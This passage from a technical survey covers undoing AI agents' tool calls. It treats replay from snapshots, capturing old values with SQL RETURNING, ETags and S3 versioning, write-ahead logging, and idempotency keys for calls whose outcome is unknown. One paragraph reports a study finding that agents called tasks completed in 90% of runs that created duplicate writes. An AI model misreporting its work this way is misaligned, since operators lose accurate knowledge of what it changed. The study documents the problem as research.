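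With this mixture, recovery was about ten times faster than with plain command logging and only slightly slower than with ARIES, at a throughput close to that of command logging. The tenfold gain depends on transactions that span machines; without them, plain command logging recovered about as quickly as the other methods. Yao and colleagues were also recovering from crashes, so the stored values that helped were new ones. Their reasoning still applies to an agent's log, where storing a result is most useful when the call is slow to repeat or many later calls depend on it.

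### Rewind, repair and replay for e-mail

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, used a snapshot and a command log for actual undo. Their example is an administrator who sets up a spam filter incorrectly, so that a mail server loses good messages until somebody notices. Restoring a backup would fix the filter but lose all the mail that had arrived since. Their system, Operator Undo, works in three steps:

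1. *Rewind* returns the server's entire disk, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. *Repair* lets the administrator change anything, from one setting to the mail software itself.
3. *Replay* runs the users' logged requests and the incoming deliveries again on the repaired server.

Replaying after-images would overwrite the repair with the faulty filter's results. The log has to hold the requests that users and senders made instead. A proxy, a program that sits between them and the server, records each request before the server acts on it, so the log can include messages that the misconfigured server later rejected.

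Mail programs refer to messages by numbers that can change when somebody adds or removes a message, so replaying a logged "delete message 7" after a repair might delete the wrong one. Brown and Patterson gave every message and folder a permanent identifier and translated it into the current number or name during replay.

A repair may also change messages that users have already read. For example, the corrected filter may remove one from a user's mailbox. The system therefore stores a short fingerprint of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message the user had seen is missing or different, the system puts a note in the mailbox to explain and apologise. It ignores new messages and changes in order. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept such changes if they were given an explanation, but had not yet tested the system with people.

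Users may also have acted on what they read, for example by deleting a message because of contents that the replay has now changed. In such cases the system cancels later commands that would destroy or overwrite data, and notifies the user. It also doesn't retry a request that failed the first time if the user saw the failure, since the user has probably found another way. If mail can't be delivered, the system immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed for now, but typically waits four hours before making the failure final, which gives an administrator time to fix the server and deliver the message.

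The extra delay ranged from 62 milliseconds for an empty delivery session to 484 milliseconds for the median session of reading mail. The log would take up an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold three and a half weeks of records for 10,000 users. The size had to be estimated because a software bug more than doubled the size of the measured log. Copies of incoming mail made up 71% of the log, so a command log is small only if the commands' arguments are small.

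Undo was slow. Rewinding a server with 10,000 users took nearly ten minutes, although the storage system's own restore function, which destroys all later snapshots, took eight seconds. Replay ran at 1.3 times the original speed under peak load, so an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes to replay. With 500 users, replay ran 29 times faster than the original traffic. During an undo, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new deliveries had to wait.

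### Changing one query and replaying its dependents

Most commands are unrelated to the one being removed, so *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) replays far fewer of them. It runs on top of an ordinary SQL database and can add, remove or change a past query. It records which table columns each query reads and writes, and groups queries by the rows they affect.

Suppose an attacker transfers $100 from Alice's bank account to Bob's. Later, the bank opens an account for Charlie and produces Alice's monthly statement. To remove the transfer, Ultraverse has to produce the statement again, because the statement depends on Alice's transactions. It doesn't have to redo the opening of Charlie's account. The replay runs in a temporary copy while the bank keeps operating, and the software locks the live database only to copy the corrected data into it.

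Ultraverse logs the results of functions such as the current time or a random number on the first run and reuses them during replay. It also stores a fingerprint of each changed table after every query. If the fingerprints during replay match the stored ones, Ultraverse stops early because the remaining queries can make no further difference.

This method was much faster than replaying every later transaction that changed data. For a history of one billion transactions, the TPC-C benchmark took 8.5 hours instead of 84.6. A telecoms benchmark with 200,000 subscribers took 0.4 hours instead of 95.8, because few of its transactions affect the same subscriber. The extra logging slowed normal operation by between 0.6% and 9.5%. Both methods started from an existing backup, so these times exclude the work needed to have one from the right moment.

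Ko and colleagues also show that replaying a log of database commands exactly can still produce a wrong result. Suppose a banking program reads a balance of $200, subtracts $100 in its own code and sends the database the command "set the balance to 100". If an earlier correction reduces the starting balance to $150, the replayed command still sets it to $100 instead of $50. Their solution requires developers to write the program's calculations as database procedures, so that replay repeats the subtraction too. Ko and colleagues rewrote the benchmark programs this way for their tests.

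People's decisions are harder because Ultraverse "cannot replay a human mind". If a correction leaves Alice with $50, her later payment of $100 fails during replay. That is correct under the bank's rules, but Alice might have sent a smaller amount if she had known she had only $50. An engineer can supply different inputs for the replay, but must guess what she would have done.

### Replaying an agent's calls

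Much agent software can go back to a checkpoint and have the model redo some or all of the later work. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of 12 systems for saving and restoring agents, describes how LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents from connected steps, repeats both the model calls and the tool calls that come after the chosen checkpoint. CrewAI, another toolkit, skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete.

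For undo, the software has to replay the recorded calls without consulting the model, because the model can choose different calls on a second run. Some systems are built to encourage this. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, then lets the agent continue with information from its earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. That makes sense for an agent stuck on a task, but it doesn't work for removing one bad call and keeping four good ones, since the agent might word the email differently or never create the new customer.

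A command log plus a snapshot is enough only if the snapshot can restore the data that the agent's tool calls changed. According to *ACRFence* (2026), restoring an agent's local state leaves its actions on outside services in place, and none of the 12 agent frameworks it surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. An agent restored to a point before it added credit may therefore add it again.

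Now suppose the company controls the customer database and the contracts folder, and has a snapshot of both from just before the agent's five calls. The log records each call and its result. Replay does not send the email again, whichever call is unwanted.

| Unwanted call | Result of replaying the others | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| create_customer | The new customer is gone | Later calls that refer to customer 871 |
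| add_credit (412, 30) | Credit of 120 | The email, if it mentioned a credit of 150 |
| set_phone (412, 555-0199) | 555-0142 | The email, if it confirmed the new number |
| delete_file (contracts/412.pdf) | The file is back, from the snapshot | Later calls that saved another file under that name |
| send_email | The data is the same as before the undo | Whether the customer needs a correction |

With a snapshot, the command log is enough to restore the phone number and the file, which it could not do by itself. The email still cannot be reversed.

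The returned id can also cause trouble when the new customer should be kept. Suppose the agent had first created a duplicate customer, number 870, by mistake. If the replay software reruns the log without that call, the server may give the number 870 to the next new customer, who originally got 871. A later logged call that adds credit to customer 871 will then fail or, worse, credit the wrong customer. The software needs something like Brown and Patterson's permanent identifiers so that it can replace 871 with the new number wherever it appears in later calls.

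The model's calculations cause the same problem as the banking program's subtraction. If the agent had only a set_credit tool, it would read the credit of 120, add 30 itself and set the credit to 150. If somebody later removed an earlier command that had wrongly raised the credit from 100 to 120, the right result would be 130, but the replay would still write 150. Ko and colleagues moved program code into a database procedure. Developers can't do that with a language model's reasoning, but they can give the agent an add_credit tool so that the database does the arithmetic.

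Some calls no longer make sense once the unwanted call is left out of the replay. Suppose the agent marked customer 412's account as closed by mistake, then deleted the contract because the account was closed. Replaying everything except the closure deletes the contract again. Comparing what each call wrote would not reveal the connection, because the calls affected different data and were linked through the model's decision.

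Logging what the agent read would let the software flag every call made after the agent read the closed account. It would flag too many, because whatever an agent reads stays in its context and might influence anything it does afterwards. Ding and colleagues found a related gap in agent memory systems that borrow checkpoints from operating systems. These systems can save earlier states but don't connect them to the decisions that bad data has affected. Brown and Patterson's cautious rule seems the best available. Under it, the software replays flagged calls that only add something, but holds back those that delete or overwrite and asks a person about them.

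A snapshot and a command log are enough when the agent works in a database or folder its operator controls, every write goes through the log, and few later calls depend on the unwanted one. They are rarely enough for an outside service, because the operator usually can't load an old snapshot or obtain other users' commands.

Replay can still be useful when rebuilding the whole database to restore one phone number isn't worthwhile. An administrator can run the commands on a spare copy, stop just before the agent's call, and read the old number, 555-0142. This recovers the before-image that nobody saved. The live database can stay in service until the administrator is ready to write the number back.

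## Capturing the prior state at the moment of the write

Saving the old phone number when the agent overwrites it takes one extra read, whereas recovering it later from a snapshot takes a spare server and a complete command log. The simplest way to save it is the one the improved set_phone command used, which is to read the old value, log it and then write the new value. However, the log will be wrong if anybody else changes the number between the read and the write.

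### The read-then-write race

| Time | Agent's software | Colleague | Customer 412's number | Before-image in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Reads the number | | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| 9:00:02 | | Corrects the number | 555-0123 | 555-0142 |
| 9:00:04 | Writes the new number | | 555-0199 | 555-0142 |
| 9:30:00 | Undoes its write | | 555-0142 | |

The agent overwrote the colleague's correction, 555-0123, so the undo should have restored that number. Instead it restored the number the colleague had already replaced, and the agent's log doesn't contain the correction. Checking for later changes before the undo would not have helped, because just before 9:30 the record still held 555-0199, the number the agent had written.

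The risk grows with the time between the read and the write. A program that writes immediately after reading leaves a gap of milliseconds. If the log takes the old value from something the agent read earlier in its task, the gap includes the time the language model spent on its next steps, which Lyu and colleagues put at seconds to minutes. CoAgent's prepare step keeps the gap short. CoAgent also puts all the calls that pass through it in a single order, so its own agents shouldn't cause this race, but a colleague who edits the record through the company's website still can.

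### Asking the service for the old value

The most reliable remedy is a write that returns the value it replaced. In PostgreSQL, the request looks like this:

```
UPDATE customers SET phone = '555-0199'
WHERE id = 412
RETURNING old.phone;
```

The database locks the row while it updates it, so nobody else can change the row in between. In the timeline above, the reply would contain 555-0123.

PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* describes the same option for inserting, deleting and merging rows. The option is especially useful for an upsert, which PostgreSQL writes as an INSERT with an ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE clause. The reply contains the old values if the customer already existed; otherwise they are all empty, including the id. A single reply therefore shows whether the call created or updated a record and what it overwrote, without a prior read.

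RETURNING has been able to give the old values of an updated row since version 18. PostgreSQL (2026) released version 19 in November, but many servers run older versions, and PostgreSQL (2026) still supports versions 15 to 17. In version 16, according to PostgreSQL, RETURNING gives only the new contents of an updated row, which the agent already has. Deletions are easier because even version 16 returns the deleted row.

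Microsoft's SQL Server uses the word OUTPUT, and the prefix "deleted" refers to the old values even in an update:

```
UPDATE customers SET phone = '555-0199'
OUTPUT deleted.phone
WHERE id = 412;
```

Microsoft's *OUTPUT clause (Transact-SQL)* warns that the server returns these rows even if the statement then fails and is rolled back. Software that logs each row as it arrives would then record a change that never happened, so it should wait until the statement has succeeded. The caller also needs permission to read every column it requests, so an agent that can update phone numbers but not read them can't capture the old values this way.

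DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a setting for the same purpose. In simplified form:

```
UpdateItem
    Key:               id = 412
    UpdateExpression:  SET phone = :new
    ReturnValues:      ALL_OLD
```

ALL_OLD returns the whole item as it was before the update, while UPDATED_OLD returns only the attributes that the call changed. According to AWS's *UpdateItem*, neither uses read capacity, which is billed. ALL_OLD is safer for a log because UpdateItem creates the item if it doesn't exist, so an empty reply to UPDATED_OLD could mean either that customer 412 didn't exist or that the customer had no phone number. PutItem, which replaces a whole item, also accepts ALL_OLD, according to AWS's *returnValues*.

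Reversing even a simple addition can require the old item. If a customer has no credit attribute, DynamoDB's ADD operation starts from 0, so adding 30 gives a credit of 30. Subtracting 30 then leaves a credit of 0, but the original record had no credit attribute. A program that distinguishes "no credit account" from "an empty credit account" would treat the two records differently.

An agent that calls set_phone through MCP usually can't add any of these options itself. The tool's developer has to request the old value and either include it in the result or write it to the log.

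The old value also arrives only after the write has taken effect. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the value has changed and the agent's side has no copy of the old one.

### Saving the old value in the same transaction

If the agent's operator controls the database, one transaction can save the old value and make the change. The undo record then sits in a table next to the customer data:

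```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO undo_log (call_id, customer_id, old_phone)
    SELECT 'call-3', id, phone FROM customers
    WHERE id = 412 FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE customers SET phone = '555-0199' WHERE id = 412;
COMMIT;
```

Either both statements take effect or neither does. A lost reply no longer matters because the old number is already in the undo_log table. The method also works on PostgreSQL versions that can't return old values.

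FOR UPDATE is easy to leave out, but without it the race remains, because a transaction at PostgreSQL's default isolation level doesn't stop a colleague from committing a change between the first statement and the second. FOR UPDATE locks the row when the software reads it, so the colleague has to wait for the commit.

SQL Server can change rows and save their old values in one statement if the developer adds INTO and a table name after the OUTPUT columns. That table can't have active triggers, CHECK constraints or foreign keys, so it is best to keep the undo log in a separate table without them.

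### Writing only if the record hasn't changed

Most online services don't let outsiders open a transaction, but some attach a version tag to each record. HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and most online services use, has a standard form of tag known as an ETag. The agent's software sends the tag back in an If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current:

```
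GET /customers/412
    reply: phone 555-0142, ETag "v7"

PUT /customers/412          (the record with phone 555-0199)
If-Match: "v7"
    reply: Precondition Failed
```

The write fails because the colleague's correction changed the tag to "v8". The software then reads the record again, logs 555-0123 and retries with the new tag. When a write succeeds, the number in the log is therefore the one that the write replaced.

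Conditional requests were originally meant to protect the other person's work. In the 2014 version of the standard, Fielding describes them as a way to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's change. A write that returns the old value makes a colleague's correction recoverable but still overwrites it, whereas a conditional write lets the agent see the correction first and perhaps leave it alone. The agent will occasionally have to retry, sometimes unnecessarily, because the tag usually covers the whole record and so an unrelated edit, such as a new postal address, changes it too.

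Amazon's file storage service, S3, supports both directions. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* gives commands of this form:

```
aws s3api put-object --bucket company-files
    --key contracts/412.pdf --body new.pdf
    --if-match "6805f2cfc46c0f04559748bb039d69ae"
```

The upload fails if somebody has changed or deleted the file. To create a file, the software can send `--if-none-match "*"` instead, and S3 refuses the upload if a file with that name already exists. A successful upload then proves that the before-image was "no such file", which resolves the ambiguity of a `write_file` tool. According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, a bucket's owner can also require these conditions with a bucket policy, so that a tool that omits them gets an error instead of overwriting a file.

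DynamoDB can compare the value itself, so with the condition "phone = :old", the update goes through only if the number is still the one the agent read. The call's arguments then include the old number, so a command log is enough to reverse the update. If the condition fails, DynamoDB can return the current item in the error reply, which saves another read.

If-Match is not dependable across HTTP services in general. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, requires a server to evaluate the header before it carries out the request (RFC Editor, 2022). However, Thomson (2025) explains on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this rule applies only to servers that support the header, and that support is optional and not planned for most servers. A server without support makes the change and reports success, so the log may hold a stale value with no sign of the error. A developer can check for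 support by writing to a test record with a deliberately wrong tag. If the write succeeds, the server is ignoring the header.

The tag must also come from the same address and format as the write, because an ETag identifies one representation of a record, such as a particular page or file format, and the same record may be available in several. Jurkovikj's *Semantic Validators for HTTP* proposes a second kind of tag for this reason.

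### Letting the storage keep old versions

Some storage systems keep the old data themselves, whoever makes the change. If versioning is on for an S3 bucket, an upload under an existing name adds a new version and keeps the earlier one, and a deletion only places a marker on top. In a bucket without versioning, an ordinary upload overwrites the file for good. The agent's log needs to hold only the version id that S3 returns for the agent's upload. To undo the change, an administrator looks up the version just before it and downloads that:

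```
aws s3api get-object --bucket company-files
    --key contracts/412.pdf
    --version-id <the previous version's id> old.pdf
```

The race disappears because the list also includes the colleague's version. Copies kept by the agent's own software can miss that version. For files and simple records, CoAgent saves a copy after every write that passes through it, but it would have no copy of an edit the colleague made elsewhere.

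SQL Server's temporal tables similarly move each replaced row to a history table, along with the dates between which it was valid. The database products Dolt and Neon let users branch a whole database, much as programmers branch code.

This method depends on settings that someone else controls. Versioning must already be on when the agent writes, and a clean-up rule may delete old versions before anybody notices the mistake. An agent with broad permissions might also be able to delete them. It makes sense to check the settings for each bucket and table before the agent starts, and to save a separate copy if the retention period is missing or short.

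### Planarian's state proxy

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add capture to a database tool without changing the agent or the database. Planarian is a runtime that can roll back an agent's local files, running programs and changes to outside services to an earlier point. For outside services, it uses a state proxy, a program between the agent and the service's MCP server. The agent's software connects to the proxy as if it were the real server, and the proxy forwards the calls to that server.

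When the agent sends an SQL statement that changes data, the proxy goes through these steps:

1. It takes a lock, so that it handles one request at a time.
2. It checks whether it can rewrite the request in a form that it will be able to undo. If it can't, it rejects the request before anything reaches the database.
3. It builds a single transaction from three statements. The pre-image statement copies the table data that the change is about to affect. The agent's original statement follows. The post-image statement records the keys of the affected rows.
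4. It works out the compensating action and sends the transaction to the database's MCP server.
5. If the transaction succeeds, it adds the compensating action to an undo log.

The two copies have different uses, depending on the type of change:

| Agent's statement | Needed from the pre-image | Needed from the post-image | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a new customer | Nothing | The key, 871 | Delete row 871 |
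| Set customer 412's phone number | The old row | Nothing | Write the old values back |
| Delete customer 733 | The old row | Nothing | Insert the row again |

To restore the state from an earlier point in time, Planarian looks up how many calls the proxy had handled by then and runs the compensating actions for all later calls, newest first. This works because the lock keeps the log in the order in which the changes took effect. If an outside service can create versions or branches, as Dolt and Neon can, the proxy uses that feature and doesn't need to rewrite anything.

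Planarian rejects calls it can't undo, whereas RAC treats a tool with no known compensation as harmless. Planarian's rule is safer, but it also blocks calls a user may well want, such as sending an email. Any exception would need a separate approval.

So far the proxy is a prototype for SQL databases. The rewriting rules are specific to each server, so a calendar or mail service would need its own rules. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Planarian as a whole added only about 3% to the time an agent took on a set of database tasks.

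A harder limitation is that Planarian guarantees consistency only if the service is "logically isolated by tenant", meaning that no other user's activity affects the data the agent can read or change. That is true of a database set up for one agent, but not of a company's customer records, which colleagues edit all day. The proxy's lock covers only requests that go through the proxy, and putting three statements in one transaction doesn't by itself prevent a colleague from changing the data between the first and the second.

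Suppose the agent adds 30 to the credit of every customer whose credit is below 100. The pre-image statement copies the customers who match. A colleague then lowers customer 733's credit from 110 to 90 and commits, and the agent's statement raises it to 120. Customer 733's key is now in the post-image but not in the pre-image. An undo would at best leave this customer's credit at 120. If it treated every key that appears only in the post-image as a newly added row, it would delete the customer.

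Adding FOR UPDATE to the pre-image statement would lock the rows it finds, but not customer 733's row, which didn't match when the statement ran. On PostgreSQL 18 or later, a developer using this design could attach RETURNING to the agent's own statement to get the old values and keys of exactly the rows it changed. On older versions, a stricter isolation level makes one of the two conflicting transactions fail and start again.

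### Changes that the before-image misses

Capturing the prior state at the right moment doesn't help if the software saves too little of it. Lyu and colleagues point out that software can't determine from a tool call alone what the call will affect. In CoAgent, each tool's developer therefore declares which objects the tool reads and writes. This declaration may be incomplete, and several database features make that likely.

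**Cascading deletes.** If the orders table has a foreign key to customers with the option ON DELETE CASCADE, deleting customer 412 also deletes the customer's 37 orders, along with any delivery records that depend on those. RETURNING gives back only the customer's row. A related option, SET NULL, keeps the orders but erases the customer's id from them. The database's catalog lists these foreign keys. A tool can use them to find and save every dependent row before the deletion, or it can refuse to delete a customer who still has dependent rows. Refusing makes the agent delete the orders first, in separate calls that each have their own before-image.

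**Triggers** are code that a database runs whenever a table changes. A trigger on the customers table might update a monthly total in another table, and neither RETURNING nor OUTPUT would report that update. Triggers can also change the row itself. PostgreSQL returns the row after its triggers have modified it, while SQL Server returns the values from before its triggers ran. If a trigger reformats 555-0199 as +1 555 0199, a SQL Server log would hold the first form and the table the second. A later check for changes since the agent's write would then wrongly report that someone had changed the number.

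SQL Server also has INSTEAD OF triggers, which replace the requested change with something else, or with nothing. Microsoft notes that OUTPUT then returns rows as if the change had happened, even if no data changed. An undo based on those rows would reverse an operation that had no effect. Similarly, PostgreSQL's rewrite rules can turn a deletion into an update. The reply may then contain new values for a row that the agent asked to delete, and the undo has to reverse the update instead of reinserting the row.

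Bulk changes select their targets by a condition, and the set of matching records can change after the software has listed them. Lyu and colleagues measured a case on a live server cluster. An agent listed the programs running a faulty version. At 6.1 seconds into the test, a second agent created another program with the same version. The first agent repaired three of the listed programs at 8.2 seconds and missed the new one. A single command to repair every program with the faulty version would have changed the new program too, but a before-image based on the earlier list would not have included its old state.

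Paging can silently leave gaps in the before-images. Suppose a service lists 100 customers at a time, and an agent is about to remove the tag "newsletter" from all 250 who have it. Software that reads only the first page saves 100 before-images. Reading all three pages can still miss a customer if the service counts pages by position. If a colleague deletes a customer on page 1 just after the software has read that page, the first customer on page 2 moves up to page 1, and the software never reads that record. Asking for "the next 100 after customer 5310" avoids this problem, if the service supports it. If the bulk call returns the ids it changed, the software can compare them with the ones it saved.

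### Data that nobody can read or write back

Some fields accept new values but don't reveal the old ones. A service normally stores a password in scrambled form and leaves it out of replies, and it may show an access key only once, when it creates the key. If an agent resets either, no before-image is possible. Services sometimes return a row of asterisks in place of the secret, which is worse than returning nothing, because if the log records the asterisks as the old value, an undo would set the password to them. The tool's developer should list such fields, leave them out of every before-image, and treat any call that changes one as irreversible by the caller.

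Other data can be read but not written back. If an agent deletes customer 412 and an undo recreates the customer, many services assign a new id and creation date. Invoices for customer 412 then refer to a record that no longer exists. Weber and colleagues found the same problem with the ids and creation times of rented servers. Similarly, a tool can save a list of running programs but can't restart them by writing the list back.

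Creating something can also leave a trace after it is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi tested an agent's tool that creates a table with automatically numbered rows in SQLite, a small database system. Deleting the table left behind an internal table that SQLite had created to track the row numbers. Because of this leftover, which is harmless in most cases, they class the action as compensable rather than exactly restorable.

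Permissions are easy to forget because they often aren't part of the data. A copy of contracts/412.pdf contains the contract, but not the list of people who may open it. If an agent restores the file by uploading that copy, the file may get the folder's default permissions, and colleagues who previously had no access could now read it. The before-image should include the owner and the access list even if the agent isn't allowed to set them, so that an administrator can restore them.

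According to Waghmare and Sufi, a saved copy of a private file justifies calling the change to that file restorable, but not any payment, access change or automatic process that the same call triggers. They also require the audit record of each such call to include a reference to its saved copy. It would also help to store a list of what the copy leaves out, because someone who restores it months later may otherwise mistake a partial copy for a complete one.

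### Captures that don't belong together

Values saved at different times can be inconsistent with each other, even if each was accurate when it was saved. Suppose customer 412 has a credit of 120 and customer 733 a credit of 50. The agent's software saves the first value. A colleague then moves 30 from customer 412 to customer 733, which leaves 90 and 80, and the software saves the second value. An undo that restores the saved values, 120 and 80, gives the two customers a total of 200, although they had 170 both before and after the transfer.

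Guo and colleagues warn that separately captured states "could describe an environment that never existed". In their example, an agent cleans up records in an outside database and writes a report of its changes to a file on its own machine. If somebody restores only the machine, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

Planarian avoids the problem by pausing the agent while it captures the state. It waits for calls in progress to finish and holds back new ones. It then freezes the agent's programs, saves their memory and the file system, records how many calls the state proxy has handled, and lets the programs continue. If any part of the capture fails, Planarian doesn't accept the result as a restore point. It can't freeze the outside service, so this method also depends on nobody else using the agent's data there.

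Within a single database, a transaction can replace the freeze. In PostgreSQL, a transaction at the "repeatable read" level reads all the data as it stood at its first query, so the software would save 120 and 50, however many transfers took place while it was reading.

No such transaction covers two separate services, but version tags can establish that the saved values belong together:

1. Read every record and its tag.
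2. When the last read has finished, fetch all the tags again.
3. If no tag has changed, every saved value was current at the moment between the two rounds. If one has, start again.

This works only if a service never reuses a tag. Some services calculate the tag from the record's contents, so it returns to its old value if somebody changes the record and then changes it back. If the data changes often, the software may have to start again many times, so it should give up after a few attempts and hold back the agent's call. If a service has no tags, the log can still record the time of each read, so that whoever restores the values can see which ones might be inconsistent with each other.

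## Storing the undo record before the action runs

An accurate before-image is useless if the program that captured it crashes before saving it. Databases prevent this with the write-ahead rule, which requires the log record to be saved before the changed data. An agent's software can apply the same rule to tool calls, but *LogAct* (2026), a design for running agents on a shared log, notes a difference: database transactions have a fixed structure with undo and redo built in, whereas agents' actions can be arbitrary code with no predefined undo. The software must therefore log whatever the undo will need, along with the action itself, before the action runs.

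### A write-ahead procedure for tool calls

1. Log the intent: the tool, its arguments, the time, the task, and an idempotency key (a unique code for this one action) if the service accepts one.
2. Capture the before-image and its version tag, save them in durable storage, wait for the storage to confirm, and add their location to the log entry.
3. Send the call. If the service supports it, make the call conditional on the version tag.
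4. Log the reply, including any new id, new version tag and old value that the service returned.
5. Check the reply against the before-image and mark the entry complete.

For a large file such as contracts/412.pdf, the software should save the copy first and then log its location. If it logged the location first, a crash could leave an entry that points to a missing copy. Saving the copy also gives a colleague more time to change the original between the read and the write, so the condition in step 3 matters more than it would for a quick read into memory. If the service refuses the call because the tag has changed, the software goes back to step 2. If the reply in step 4 contains an old value that differs from the saved one, the software should keep the returned value.

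The software should log a tool's reply before passing it to the agent. Otherwise the agent could learn that its new customer is number 871 and start adding credit, and a crash would leave a log without that number. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a language model, requires this order. It also requires the software to log any call with side effects before the tool starts.

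| Crash after | What the log contains | What recovery should do |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The intent | Mark the call "not run". If somebody still wants it, resume at step 2 |
| Step 2 | The intent and the before-image | Treat the outcome as unknown |
| Step 3 | The intent and the before-image | Treat the outcome as unknown |
| Step 4 | The intent, the before-image and the reply | Do the check in step 5. Don't send the call again |
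| Step 5 | A complete entry | Nothing. If the agent needs the result again, return the logged reply |

The log is the same after steps 2 and 3, although the service has received nothing after step 2 and may have changed the data after step 3. Writing "sending" just before step 3 narrows the gap between the log and the call, but a crash within that gap still leaves the same log as a crash after the call. *L3M* (2026) describes another agent runtime that stores its records before the actions they authorise, and acknowledges that an effect and the record of its result remain two separate operations. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, labels such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", and after a crash it uses that label even for calls that never started. This mistake is safer because it leads to an unnecessary check, whereas wrongly labelling a call "not run" can lead to a duplicate.

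For complete entries, *AgentRewind* follows the last row of the table: on recovery it returns the recorded result without running the tool again.

"Durable" can mean two things. Handing a record to the operating system protects it if the agent's program crashes, while forcing it onto the disk takes longer but also protects it from a power failure. Joshi chose to hand records to the operating system, and the harness passed tests that killed it before, during and after a tool call. For calls to outside services, forcing the record onto the disk seems worth the delay, because a power failure can wipe the log entry from the agent's computer while leaving the customer's new phone number in the service's database.

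### When nobody knows whether the call took effect

Suppose customer 412 has a credit of 120, and the call to add 30 to it times out. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the service may have carried it out but the reply was lost. Reading the credit may not show which of these happened. If the credit is now 150, the addition probably took effect, unless a colleague added the same amount. If it is still 120, the request may have been lost or may yet arrive.

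*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle such cases, using nine models and 25,930 runs. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, injects faults, and compares the agent's report with a ledger of what happened. When told to perform each action exactly once, the six strongest models usually read the data back before retrying, and duplicated only 0.5% of the writes whose reply was lost. But they duplicated 56% when the original request was still on its way. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so an agent's report is not a reliable basis for marking a log entry complete.

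Li proves that a more careful model can't fix the late case by checking harder. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀, and repeating its action would have a further effect. In one world the request never runs. In another it runs after a delay *δ*, and until then every read gives the same result in both worlds. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* in the first world has to resend the request by *t*₀ + *T*. If *δ* is long enough, the agent has seen exactly the same things in the second world, so it resends the request there too, and the action runs twice once the original arrives.

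Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If no request takes longer than *Δ* to run, and a finished change takes at most *λ* to show up in reads, then a read after *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* is conclusive. Few services document such a limit. In LIMBO, with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

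Local commands can also finish after being reported as aborted. In one mode of Joshi's harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its side effect.

An idempotency key solves the problem on the service's side. The service carries out each key at most once, and answers any repeat with the original result. It no longer matters whether the first request was lost, finished or late, because the software can resend with the same key until it gets a reply. Li gave four models the same tasks with the services' usual rules, under which only a few writes accept keys, and again with keys available on every write:

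| What happened to the request | Duplicates, usual rules | Duplicates, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Among the late requests, the remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or when the agent made up a new one for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". Agents resent a request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. The agent's software, not the model, should therefore create the key and log it in step 1 so that it survives a crash.

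Idempotency keys also help with undo. If the reply to create_customer is lost, resending the request with the same key returns the id, 871, that the undo needs.

Undoing a call is risky when its outcome is unknown. If the credit still reads 120, the software might reverse nothing, and the addition of 30 could arrive a minute later. If the call has an idempotency key, the software can resend the addition with the same key, wait for a definite reply, and then subtract 30. Resending would be a bad way to cancel an email or a deletion, because the repeat might be the first attempt to take effect.

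For an overwrite, a condition on the version tag can also keep a retry from applying the change twice. If the original set_phone call and its retry both require tag "v8", whichever arrives first changes the tag and the service refuses the other. A refusal could also mean that someone else changed the record, so the software then reads the phone number to check whether the change was its own.

Some writes have no key, no tag and no way to check whether they went through. Agents duplicated these less often (13%) than writes they could read back (28% to 31%). The stronger models usually asked a human operator when they had nothing to read, but became falsely confident when a read was misleading. The simulated operator could always look up the truth, which a real operator often can't do.

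### Rules for acting before the outcome is known

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, from October 2026, describes recovery software that accounts for the expiry of keys and of an agent's authority. The software keeps a list of every state the services could be in, given the replies so far, and allows an action only if it would add no new violation in any of them. It may resend a request while the key is valid, but not on the basis of an expired key, because the service may treat the repeat as a new request. A read that finds nothing isn't enough to justify a retry while an earlier request could still arrive. Revoking the agent's access may not stop a request that the service has already accepted, if the service checks permission only when it accepts requests.

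The software also distinguishes between a task that looks finished and one it can certify as finished because nothing still to arrive could invalidate the result.

The researchers first compared five policies on 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead certified 28 cases as safely completed, as did each of three simpler policies, two of which followed fixed rules for checking, waiting and retrying. The fifth policy, which stopped at once, certified two. Compared with one of the rule-based policies, the planner reduced simulated fees from 192 to 188 but increased computing time from 0.14 to 9.5 seconds.

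Two small language models then chose the actions. In 58 pairs of runs, the models completed 30 tasks when they saw the planner's recommendation and 9 when they saw only the evidence. The same safety check blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the recommendation and 317 without it. This is good evidence that these models needed advice, but weak evidence that the advice should come from a planner, since the models never received advice from the fixed rules that had tied with the planner. The software also had a list of every possible delay and outcome in advance, which real services don't supply. Fixed rules look like the better starting point for an undo log.

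In the first test, each of the four active policies left nine cases unresolved and passed six of those to a person. A log needs an "unresolved" status so that such cases can be passed on in the same way. The entry should include the original request and its key, the before-image, the known effects, any other effects that are still possible, and the steps that are still safe.

### If the before-image can't be saved

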